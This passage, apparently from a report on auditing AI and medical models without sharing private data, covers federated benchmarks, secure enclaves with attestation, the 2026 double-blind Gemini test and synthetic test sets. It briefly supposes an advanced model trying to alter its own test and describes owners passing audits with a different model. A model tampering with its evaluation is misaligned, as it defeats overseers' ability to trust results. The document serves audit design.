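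3. The model owner puts its model in a container and uploads it to an online registry. If the model passes a compatibility test, the committee can admit it to the benchmark.
4. The hospital downloads the model, reviews it for safety and approves the run. The model makes its predictions, and the scoring container compares them with the hospital's labels.
5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them. MedPerf combines the scores from all the sites and shares them under the committee's rules.

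An auditor would normally work through the committee, since it chooses the measures and controls access to the combined results.

Running a stranger's program next to patient records is risky because the program could send the records elsewhere. In an earlier description of the platform, *MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2021), new code therefore gets no network access and can read only some of the hospital's files. Owners also register a hash of their data or model, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The platform can then check that two models were tested on the same data without holding the data itself.

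This method is riskier for the model owner because every hospital receives a copy of the model. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge this risk and mention encrypted hardware as one possible protection. They also want MedPerf to work with models that companies offer only over the internet, such as GPT-4. A container would send each case to the company, but the records would then leave the hospital.

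The pilot studies mostly tested whether the software worked. Two, on outlining brain tumours and the pancreas, used public datasets, with each dataset standing in for a hospital. A third used private videos of operations to test whether models could recognise the stage of surgery. Another set of experiments ran the platform in the cloud. Users complained about thin documentation and poor error records. They also had too little information about the datasets, so committees had to check by hand whether a model and a dataset were compatible.

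### Failures at some hospitals

The 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge was a much harder test of MedPerf. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports how 41 models performed on 2,625 test cases at 32 institutions on six continents. The models had to outline three regions of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans.

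The main measure was the Dice score, which compares a model's outline A with a reference outline B:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

If two outlines each cover 100 points and share 90, the score is 0.9. Human experts who outline the same tumour typically score about 0.83 against each other.

The best model had a median score above 0.9 at most hospitals. At several others, most models did noticeably worse, especially on the core of the tumour and on the parts that light up after an injection of contrast dye. The leading models scored similarly within each hospital, but scores varied much more between hospitals, so a test at only one or two of the good ones would have made the problem look solved.

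Most of the drops in average score were moderate, but the best model also failed badly on individual patients, even at hospitals that had supplied some of its training data. When Zenk and colleagues looked at failures, they found that models had mistaken signs of other diseases for swelling around the tumour, or had missed small growths separate from the main one. They could examine failures only in the scans that the organisers already held centrally.

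Preparing the sites took several weeks of emails, log files and video calls. Five institutions could run only some of the models, partly because older submissions did not work with their graphics processors. The organisers left four institutions out of the ranking. Computing time was a smaller problem, because a single processor could run all 41 models on 100 patients in 86 hours.

### Combining the sites

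Suppose three hospitals test the same model and each returns the number of cases and the number of failures.

| Hospital | Cases | Failures | Failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.1 points |
| B | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 0.6 points |
| C | 100 | 20 | 20% | 4.0 points |

The pooled rate is 160 failures in 11,100 cases, or 1.4%, which is the chance of a failure on a case drawn at random from the whole set. The average of the three hospitals' rates is (1% + 4% + 20%) / 3, or 8.3%, which is the chance of a failure if someone first picks a hospital at random and then picks a case there at random. For a patient at hospital C, the relevant rate is that hospital's own, 20%.

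The pooled rate is often the wrong figure even for the patients of these three hospitals. Hospital C may have supplied 100 cases because it had time to label only 100. If the hospitals treat 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 such patients a year, the expected number of failures is 50 + 120 + 400 = 570 in 10,000, or 5.7%. An auditor who wants the rate for a population has to weight each site by its share of that population rather than its share of the test cases.

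The average depends heavily on small sites. Its standard error is 1.3 percentage points, nearly all of it from hospital C's 100 cases, compared with 0.1 for the pooled rate. These figures apply only to the three hospitals in the test. To predict the average rate at other hospitals, the auditor also has to allow for how much hospitals differ. If A, B and C were a random sample of hospitals, the standard error of the average would be about 5.9 points, so three hospitals provide very little information about the rest, however many cases they supply.

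The choice between the pooled rate and the average across sites can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model fails on 1.3% of cases at A, 3% at B and 5% at C. Its pooled rate is 1.5%, slightly worse than the first model's 1.4%, but its average across sites is 3.1%, compared with 8.3% for the first model. Zenk and colleagues weighted every institution equally in their ranking so that large sites would not dominate it. An auditor should choose which figure to use before seeing the results, and publish the rate for each site either way.

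Sites can pool failure rates by adding up their failures and cases, but they can't pool AUCs this way. AUC compares each patient who has the disease with each patient who doesn't, including patients at different hospitals. If site k has p_k patients with the disease and n_k without it, the combined data contain (Σ p_k)(Σ n_k) such pairs. The sites' own AUCs cover only the Σ p_k n_k pairs in which both patients are at the same site.

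For example, suppose a model gives every cancer patient at one hospital a score of 0.9 and every healthy patient 0.8. At a second hospital of the same size and mix, where the scanners are different, the scores are 0.3 and 0.2. The model ranks patients perfectly within each hospital, so both AUCs are 1. But when the data are combined, it ranks the second hospital's cancer patients below the first hospital's healthy ones. It therefore misranks one in four pairs of cancer and healthy patients, and the combined AUC is 0.75. If the second hospital's scores had also been 0.9 and 0.8, the site AUCs would still have been 1, but the combined AUC would have been 1 too. The combined AUC therefore can't be calculated from the site AUCs alone.

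The site AUCs also don't show whether one threshold works at every site. With a threshold of 0.5, this model would recall every healthy patient at the first hospital and miss every cancer at the second. Mia had a milder form of this problem in Grampian.

The auditor cannot calculate a combined median from site summaries either, but can ask each site for more detail. If every hospital reports how many sick and how many healthy patients scored between 0 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, the auditor can add up the counts and closely approximate the combined AUC. However, these tables have many cells with small counts, which can reveal more about individual patients than a single score does.

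### Sending a question to the data

MedPerf's committee chooses the measures in advance. An auditor with a new question can instead send code, which the data holder reads, approves and runs. OpenSAFELY's users work in a similar way with NHS records. PySyft, OpenMined's software for running code this way, also works on a company's internal data.

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a demonstration with EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. EleutherAI hosted a non-public training set of over 200,000 documents. Most came from the web, but the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) had supplied some that contained sensitive information about biological agents. The evaluator wanted to know whether the set contained material on the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and the respiratory virus RSV, three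 relatively harmless agents that stood in for dangerous ones.

The evaluator never saw the real documents. It first received mock data with the same structure but none of the content. It then wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and submitted it. The program gave more weight to words that are common in one document but rare in the others. EleutherAI could read the code and ask for changes before running it. The search flagged roughly 60 documents, and EleutherAI inspected them before releasing a summary.

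The search worked well for "subtilis", where it found 79% of the relevant documents and 79% of the documents it returned were relevant. For "influenza" it found 57%, and only 21% of what it returned was relevant. For "RSV" the figures were 60% and 11%.

This was enough to show that the training set contained the material, which was the demonstration's only purpose. A search that found nothing would have been poor evidence that the material was absent, because a method that finds 57% of relevant documents would miss a single one 43% of the time. OpenMined could calculate these percentages only because the relevant documents were already known. In a real audit they would not be, so OpenMined advises auditors to measure how well their method works before they send it.

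PySyft has also run on commercial data. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, reports that four outside researchers used PySyft to study logs from the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. The project ended in November 2023. The software added noise to the results under differential privacy, and the companies set the privacy budget.

The case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. That conclusion seems too strong. At the time, PySyft was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. A company that approves each query can also refuse an awkward one, or set a privacy budget so small that the answer is mostly noise. If the company refuses, the auditor can publish the refused query, which is harder to dismiss than a general complaint about access.

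An auditor who can't see the records can still learn some of what they contain by sending queries. In Grampian, an auditor could have sent code that counted recalls by month and by software version, and would probably have found the effect of the upgrades. But the auditor would first have had to think of making that comparison, and the researchers there thought of it after looking at the data.

### Wrong labels

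When a site reports many failures, either the model or the labels may be wrong. In a yes-or-no test, a perfect model would appear to fail 10% of the time if 10% of the labels were wrong. Label errors at that rate would hide a real failure rate of 1%.

Label errors of this size do occur. After the FeTS challenge, 16 institutions were able to share scans from 1,201 patients with the organisers, who found major errors in the images or reference outlines for 125 patients (10.4%). Some outlines were empty or very noisy, and in 43 cases annotators had marked blood as tumour. Removing the bad cases hardly changed the results. Zenk and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained some of the same mistakes, in which case a model could score well by repeating them.

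The hospitals' labeling method may also have inflated the models' scores. The institutions that joined through the FeTS network started from outlines drawn by earlier models, which their experts then corrected. If an expert missed a mistake, a similar model that made the same mistake would have scored higher for it.

A hospital can look for bad labels without showing anyone its scans. Zenk and colleagues compared the labels with a strong model's outlines, and the 20% of cases that agreed least contained 54.4% of the major errors. But if the hospital corrects only the labels that disagree with a model, it removes errors that count against the model and keeps those that count in its favour, so it should also recheck a random sample of the other labels.

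A follow-up study, FeTS 2.0, had 51 institutions by August 2024, and MLCommons described data preparation as a major bottleneck. Each institution had typically used its own expert to label scans, and the experts' experience varied. The group was considering checking labels with trained models, measuring the annotators' skill, or having a central pool of experts label scans remotely at every site. The last option would make the labels most consistent, but it would let outsiders see the scans, and many hospitals join a federated test to prevent that.

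### Missing hospitals

Hospitals choose whether to take part, and those that do need suitable computers, staff to prepare the data and a manager willing to approve the work. Large teaching hospitals are therefore probably over-represented. If a model does worst on old scanners in small hospitals, testing it at more large teaching hospitals will not reveal this. The FeTS organisers want more cases from regions and patient groups that their test set under-represents.

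A hospital can also drop out after seeing its result, because under MedPerf it approves the scores before they leave the site. Suppose hospital C in the earlier example withholds its 20% rate. The pooled rate falls only from 1.4% to 1.3%, but the average of the hospitals' rates falls from 8.3% to 2.5%. A reader who did not know about hospital C would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The auditor can reduce this risk by publishing the list of sites before the test and naming those that return no scores. MedPerf's design helps because it records transactions for later audits. NIST's rule that developers cannot withdraw after submitting their software could be adapted for hospitals, although a hospital would still need to block a result that identified a patient.

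### Unseen failures and false scores

An auditor who receives only scores cannot tell whether 20 failures at one hospital have a common cause. Zenk and colleagues had few details about the scanners and patients behind their test cases, which they say limited their analysis. The auditor can ask for failures broken down by machine, software version and age group, or ask a local radiologist to review the worst cases with a standard questionnaire. Both are much easier to arrange before the test.

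The auditor also cannot easily tell whether the scores are true. A hospital that has already bought a model may prefer a good result, and a company that runs queries on its own training data has an even clearer interest in one. The company could run the code on a cleaned copy of the data or change the answer. OpenMined lists this as an unsolved problem. A registered hash shows that a file has not changed since it was registered, but not that the file was genuine to begin with.

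An auditor can partly check a site's results. Before the FeTS challenge, every site ran a reference model on a few sample cases and on its own data to find technical faults. A similar test could catch careless reporting, but a dishonest site could pass it and still falsify its scores in the real evaluation. With a secure enclave, an auditor can verify which program ran but not whether a hospital labelled its scans correctly, so a trusted person may still need to compare some labels with the original records on site. If that person checks 60 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of wrong labels, with 95% confidence.

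## Can a test run so that neither side sees the other's secrets?

An auditor who runs the model on their own machines gets a copy of its weights, and one who sends prompts to the model owner reveals the test items. In a double-blind evaluation, the auditor never sees the weights and the model owner never sees the test items. The most practical way to run one is inside a secure enclave, where the hardware encrypts the memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

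### Keys in the chip

Anyone who rents a computer from a cloud company has to trust the company in two ways, which Trask and colleagues call privacy and veracity. The company could read the customer's data. It could also secretly run a different program from the customer's and send back false results.

An enclave's defence against both begins with secret numbers, different for each chip, that the manufacturer burns into the hardware. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to produce signatures that nobody else can forge. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so an auditor can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, a signature no longer proves this.

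When an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An employee of the cloud company who copied the memory or removed the disk should therefore find only scrambled data.

Large language models also need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer this kind of protection. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a GPU proves it is genuine. The main processor sends it a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report that contains the number. Software on the main processor verifies the signature, checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and compares the GPU's firmware with NVIDIA's reference values. The two chips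 then agree on a key and encrypt everything that passes between them.

### Checking the software

Encrypted memory does not protect data if the software inside the enclave leaks it. If an enclave allowed remote login, an administrator could change the program after the auditor had checked it. Developers therefore remove remote login, keyboards and screens from an enclave's operating system and restrict what its programs can send out. Schambach and colleagues found a similar weakness in Kubernetes, which many cloud companies use to manage programs. A Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside an encrypted virtual machine and read the data there. Their own system gives the decryption keys only to the approved application, so an administrator who opens a session still cannot use the keys.

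The auditor also has to know that the enclave is running the safe software. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware of exactly which software an enclave is running. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control to it. A common design combines these hashes into one running record:

r_new = H( r_old ‖ H(next layer) )

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If anyone alters a layer, every later value of the record changes, and software that loads afterwards cannot restore the expected value. The chip signs the final record.

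The signed report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The auditor encrypts the prompts with that key, so only this enclave, running this software, can decrypt them. The report must include a random number sent by the auditor, so that nobody can present an old report as new.

A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does. For that, the auditor needs reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the published source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The auditor can then compile the code, hash the result and compare it with the hash in the attestation. Other people can do the same, and a single honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

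Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers this way, because Intel and AMD do not publish the source code of their chips' firmware. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable. The auditor already relies on the same manufacturer for the signature, and every customer gets the same firmware, so an operator cannot use the firmware to target a particular customer.

These hashes describe what the enclave loaded, which limits what they can prove about the rest of the run. Trask and colleagues speculate that if an advanced model tried to alter its own test, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would halt. But a hash taken only at loading would not change, so detecting the alteration this way would require software that keeps measuring programs while they run, as ENCLAVEX does for AI applications.

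### When both sides have secret code

So far, the enclave protects one customer from a cloud company. A double-blind evaluation has two customers, who also need protection from each other.

The classic example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing what they own. They can agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger and deletes everything. Each person reads the program, checks the attestation and then sends their number.

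An AI test is harder because some of the code is secret too. The model owner's inference code, which runs the model, can reveal the model's design, and the auditor's code can reveal how the auditor grades answers. Each side would have to send its secrets to a program it cannot read in full.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into small, standard operations. Most AI programs use public libraries such as PyTorch, in which adding two tables of numbers is one function and sending a message over a network is another. The model owner can hide parts of its code, and software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The auditor then knows that the hidden code can do arithmetic on the prompts but cannot send them to the owner. The auditor can hide parts of its own code too.

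The list does not stop secrets from leaking through the result. In principle, an auditor's program that could read the weights could disguise some of them as scores. A short result limits how much can leak. A count of failures among 1,000 prompts has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry at most log₂(1,001), or about 10 bits. Even a small language model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, holds 32 billion bits. The full text of thousands of answers could carry far more, so an owner that releases it should make sure that only its own code has access to the weights.

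Within those limits, an enclave could allow tests that are impossible with black-box access. An auditor could send in code that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) and releases only a score. Bucknall and colleagues point out that access to a model's internals allows more powerful tests than reading its replies does.

### The 2024 trial

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early trial by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2, an open model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The test ran in an enclave on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, which neither side owned.

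The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. They found the amount of technical detail burdensome and wanted something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection. The trial also left the model's architecture visible, which would not have been acceptable for one of Anthropic's own models.

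### The 2026 evaluation of Gemini

Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluation with real secrets on 27 August 2026, and a paper written with its partners gives the technical details. Two auditors tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive Google model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used prompts from MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that managed the submissions and approvals. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditors could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

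AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, the chatbot safety benchmark. No model had processed them before, so no model owner could have seen them in an earlier test. The prompts covered weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their suppliers wrote them under non-disclosure agreements, and even the working groups that defined the hazards generally did not see them.

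Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in their 2026 paper:

1. The model owner gathers the weights and the inference code, and the auditor gathers the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
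5. Each party uploads its secret files and its code, with parts blacked out if necessary.
6. Each party reads the other's visible code, checks that the hidden parts use only permitted functions, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party or parties they have chosen.

The pilot ran on Google Cloud, using an Intel processor and one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them. An official AILuminate test instead uses a group of specially trained grading models, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. A failure rate based on AVERI's grading would therefore not be directly comparable with AILuminate's published grades.

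Google could not check AVERI's grading either, since it saw neither prompts nor answers. If a model owner disputes a failure rate, the auditor could show it a random sample of the graded answers and then retire those prompts, perhaps 200 out of several thousand. The owner would also learn something about how its model fails, which a purely double-blind test does not allow.

The announcement by Isaac and colleagues, OpenMined's account and the paper all omit how often Gemini failed, and the paper does not give the number of prompts. The pilot is good evidence that large organisations can agree to such a test and complete it, but it does not show outsiders whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe.

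### What the auditors had to trust

Gemini's inference code relies partly on Google's own functions instead of open-source ones. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering for the pilot, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that every hidden part used only permitted functions. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knowingly accepted this. It matters because limiting the owner's hidden code to permitted functions stops that code from sending the prompts out.

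According to the paper, outsiders also cannot exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. The source code is open, Google publishes the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process, but Google's services sign and verify the attestation report.

Google's role as the cloud provider is arguably another gap, because the company owned both the computers used for the test and the model being tested.

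The case for enclaves rests on the assumption that the cloud provider has little reason to conspire with the chip makers against its customer. That was plausible in 2024, when Microsoft was the provider and had no stake in the test. But in 2026 the provider was Google, which stood to gain if the prompts reached its model's training data. If Google had been dishonest, it might not have needed a chip maker's help, because it also wrote the code that AVERI could not inspect and ran the services that verified the attestation.

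Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and it would have risked a great deal for a slightly better score on a small model. The pilot's main purpose was to stop prompts from slipping into later training data by accident, which Trask and colleagues worry could happen despite Google's existing contracts and no-logging rules for keeping outside prompts confidential. An enclave that shuts down after the test protects well against such accidents. However, this set-up offered less protection against a model owner determined to see the prompts than the paper's phrase "cryptographic guarantees" implies.

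Trask and colleagues reply that enclaves never completely remove the need for trust, and they plan to return to the inference code and the other security gaps. They also want to hide the model's architecture better and to link many enclaves, because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. They say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than computing.

Another remedy would be to rent the enclave from a different cloud company and have someone other than the model owner verify the attestation. Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's computers, protected by the same hardware it asks auditors to trust. Its willingness to do so would indicate how much protection it thinks enclaves give.

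The assumption about the cloud provider fits many medical tests better, because a hospital and a software company can rent an enclave from a third party. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has evaluated encrypted medical imaging models inside Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that the Gemini pilot used. This addresses a weakness of ordinary MedPerf tests, in which every hospital receives a usable copy of the model. A hospital that isn't allowed to send even encrypted records to a cloud would need its own enclave hardware, and the model owner would then have to worry about what the hospital could do to the machine.

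### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to get secrets out of enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks that infer data from patterns in encrypted memory, interrupt a program at chosen moments, or give the processor false information about its memory layout. Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with new firmware. Because the attestation covers the firmware version, an auditor can refuse to use a machine that lacks the fix.

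Physical attacks are harder to fix. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, recovers signing keys from a server by intercepting the traffic between its processor and its memory. Anyone with such a key can forge attestations. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such attacks, so an auditor has to consider who has physical access to the machine. Google had that access in the Gemini pilot.

A fix also cannot undo a leak. An auditor whose prompts leak can write new ones, at some expense, but a company whose weights leak cannot make them secret again. Companies may therefore be more cautious than auditors about running an enclave on someone else's premises.

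Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy, but it also puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose each of two types of enclave has an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break both types to fake both results, and the chance of that is 0.05², or 0.25%. But the secrets leak if either type is broken, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

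### The cost of an enclave

Both pilot papers cite an NVIDIA figure of less than 5% for the computing overhead of a GPU enclave. Schambach and colleagues measured much more when they ran Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, on an H200, the H100's successor. The overhead in throughput was about 63% with one request at a time and 35% with 64 together. This is easily manageable for an audit of a few thousand prompts, but it would be expensive for a company that served all its customers from enclaves.

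*Attestable Audits* describes a prototype built on older technology. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU, and compressed Llama 3.1 8B to fit the available memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, one of which consists of toxic requests, and compared the enclave with ordinary computers. Prices are per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Set-up | Price | Tokens per second | Toxic answers |
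|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 2.6% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper gives the second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the four cores without an enclave. Most of the 48-fold difference comes from the enclave's lack of a GPU, so GPU enclaves should be far cheaper.

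The rates of toxic answers are too close to distinguish, since each has a standard error of roughly 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points. But on a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An auditor who has to compress a model to fit it in an enclave may measure a different failure rate from the one users experience.

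### Is the tested model the one people use?

An owner could pass an audit with a cautious model and then sell a more permissive one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, so that outsiders could tell whether two tests used the same version without learning anything about it. This works only if the owner cannot attach one identifier to two versions. A hash of the model meets that condition, and Schnabl and colleagues build their system around such a hash.

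During the audit, the enclave hashes the model M, the audit code C and the test data D. It runs the test, obtains a result R and publishes a signed statement in a public log:

Sign( software record, H(M), H(C), H(D), R )

The log doesn't reveal the secret files, but it ties R to one exact model and test. The owner then serves customers from another enclave, which hashes the model as it loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit result. A user who received a harmful reply could use this statement to show a regulator that the reply came from the audited model.

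If the model is too large for the audit enclave, the owner can first have an enclave compress it and attest that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues say this lets an owner convince others that an audit of the small version validly approximates an audit of the large one. The attestation proves where the small model came from, but not that the two versions fail equally often. That has to be measured, and the fall in accuracy in their own prototype is a reason to doubt it.

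A chatbot's behaviour depends on its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it can use, as well as its weights. If the attestation covers only the weights, an owner could remove a strict filter after the audit without changing the hash. If it covers everything, any update changes the hash, and the new hash doesn't show whether the update changed one weight or replaced the whole model. Regulators would have to decide which updates need a new audit.

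The procedure for the Gemini pilot does not compare the model in the enclave with the one Google's customers use. An auditor can make that comparison by sending the same prompts to both the enclave and the public service, using prompts that no longer need to be secret, and comparing the failure rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 3%, the auditor would need to send about 3,800 prompts to each. AILuminate's 12,000 practice prompts would be enough.

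### Cryptography without an enclave

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. It relies on mathematics instead of special hardware. *Demonstrating privacy-preserving model auditing* (2025), by xD, a technology team at the US Census Bureau, gives the example of a government agency that has built a model and wants to know whether it works equally well for different demographic groups. The agency does not collect demographic data, and the Census Bureau has those data but is not allowed to share them.

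The demonstration used Private Join and Compute, an open-source protocol from Google. The bureau brings a list of ID numbers for one group. The agency brings the ID numbers of everyone in its test, each with a 1 if the model was right about that person and a 0 if it was wrong.

To find the people on both lists, the protocol turns each ID into a number h. The bureau raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the agency raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each side raises the numbers it receives to its own secret power. Because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ, the same person produces the same scrambled number on both lists. The agency shuffles the bureau's list before returning it, so the bureau can count the matches without knowing whom they represent.

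The agency also encrypts its 1s and 0s with a method that lets anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The bureau adds up the ones for the people who match and sends back the encrypted total, which only the agency can decrypt. If N people match and the model was right about K of them, the failure rate for the group is 1 − K/N. With 300 matches and 285 correct predictions, it is 5%. The two sides repeat this for each group.

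xD ran the demonstration only on public data. It hopes that the Census Bureau will one day offer such checks as a service to trusted partners. The agency would still have to be honest, because nothing in the protocol stops it from submitting a 1 for everybody. Totals for very small groups would also reveal individual results.

Adding up 1s and 0s takes far less computation than running a language model, which requires billions of multiplications for each word. Doing all of those multiplications under encryption is possible in principle but far slower than using an enclave.

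A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove to another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the model owner would first publish a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. It would then run the model on the auditor's prompts and prove that each answer came from those weights. The auditor would not have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. But the owner sees the prompts when it runs the model, so the proof protects only the owner's secrets.

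Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. In 2024, the developers of zkLLM reported that their system could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 12,000 answers would take 125 days on one machine.

After the owner commits to all its answers, the auditor can ask for proofs of 60 chosen at random instead of a proof for every answer. By the rule of three, this gives the auditor about a 95% chance of catching an owner that faked 5% of its answers. The 60 proofs would take 15 hours.

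## How is a synthetic test set made, and when can its failure rate be right?

An auditor who cannot access the private data by any of these routes can use a synthetic test set, which consists of artificial cases produced by a generative model, a simulator or a writer. The auditor can test any model on it, including one available only over the internet, and can often publish the set. But a system may fail more or less often on artificial cases than on real ones, and the auditor usually has no real cases for comparison.

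### Where the cases come from

A data holder can fit a generator to its private records. The generator learns how values vary together (for example, that blood pressure tends to rise with age) and then produces new records with similar patterns. Whoever fits the generator needs full access to the real data.

Other synthetic records come from public knowledge or written rules. The simulator Synthea, for instance, follows rules to produce coded health records for imaginary patients, without using any private records.

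A language model can also write the cases. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phantoms and Disclosures* that describing the format of a hospital's records to a language model may produce data good enough to test software. But a researcher who wants to know how treatments relate to outcomes needs data that capture the relationships in the private records. To capture them more closely, a data holder can ask the model to rewrite real records, or train it further on them. The data holder can also use the private records to vote on which of the model's drafts to keep, and add noise to the votes. With this method, the model never receives a private record.

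| How the cases are made | Access to real data | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from a generator fitted to private records | Full access for whoever fits the generator | Information about real people can leak |
| Built from public knowledge or rules | None | There are no private records to leak |
| Written by a language model from a description | None | Nothing can leak except what the model had already learned |
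| Written by a language model that rewrites or trains on private records | Full access for whoever runs the model | Same risk as a fitted generator |

### Leaks from fitted generators

Synthetic records can reveal information about real people, even though no record from a fitted generator describes a real person. As with other models trained on private records, an attacker may be able to tell whose records the generator learned from. If the dataset contains only cancer patients, knowing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (2023) goes further and reconstructs training records from synthetic datasets of a kind described as "truly anonymous". It criticizes judging privacy by how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones.

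Some attacks need only the synthetic data. Mustaquim (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, looked for clusters in synthetic health and financial records, on the theory that clusters form around real records. The attack found measurable leakage even when the generator had been trained with differential privacy, which limits such leaks but does not rule them out. For text, *The Canary's Echo* (2025) planted unusual records in the private data and checked whether an attacker who saw only the synthetic text could detect them.

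The risk depends on the generator. *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) argues that such models preserve privacy and that leaks result from improper training.

A synthetic record can also match a real person by chance. Amin and colleagues therefore split the private data at random into two parts and fit the generator to only one. They then search the synthetic data for rare details from each part, such as one person's phone number. Matches with the unused part must be accidental, so their number gives an estimate of how many matches with the other part are accidental too. On one financial dataset, the researchers counted 763 matches with personal details and attributed 271 to chance. A data holder can run this check before releasing anything, although a good result doesn't prove that the data are safe.

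Protecting privacy tends to make synthetic data less accurate, especially for unusual records. A generator that is not allowed to depend much on any one patient cannot faithfully reproduce a condition that only one patient has. This is a problem for an audit because failures often occur on unusual records.

### How far off can the failure rate be?

There is a simple limit on the error. Let P be the distribution of real cases and Q the distribution of synthetic ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of cases A:

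TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|

In a pass-or-fail test, the cases on which the system fails are one such set. Call it F. The real failure rate is P(F) and the synthetic one is Q(F), so

|P(F) − Q(F)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

*PRISM* (2026), which describes a way of making differentially private synthetic data, proves a slightly stronger version in which the two distributions have to be close only in the features that the model uses and in the correct answers. If a model uses only age and blood pressure, the generator can get every postcode wrong without affecting the failure rate.

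The limit is of little use when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary cases, which make up 98% of the real data, and on 20% of unusual cases, which make up the other 2%. Suppose also that a generator reproduces the cases within each group perfectly but produces too few unusual ones.

| | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary cases, which fail at 0.1% | 98% | 99.5% |
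| Share of unusual cases, which fail at 20% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.50% | 0.20% |

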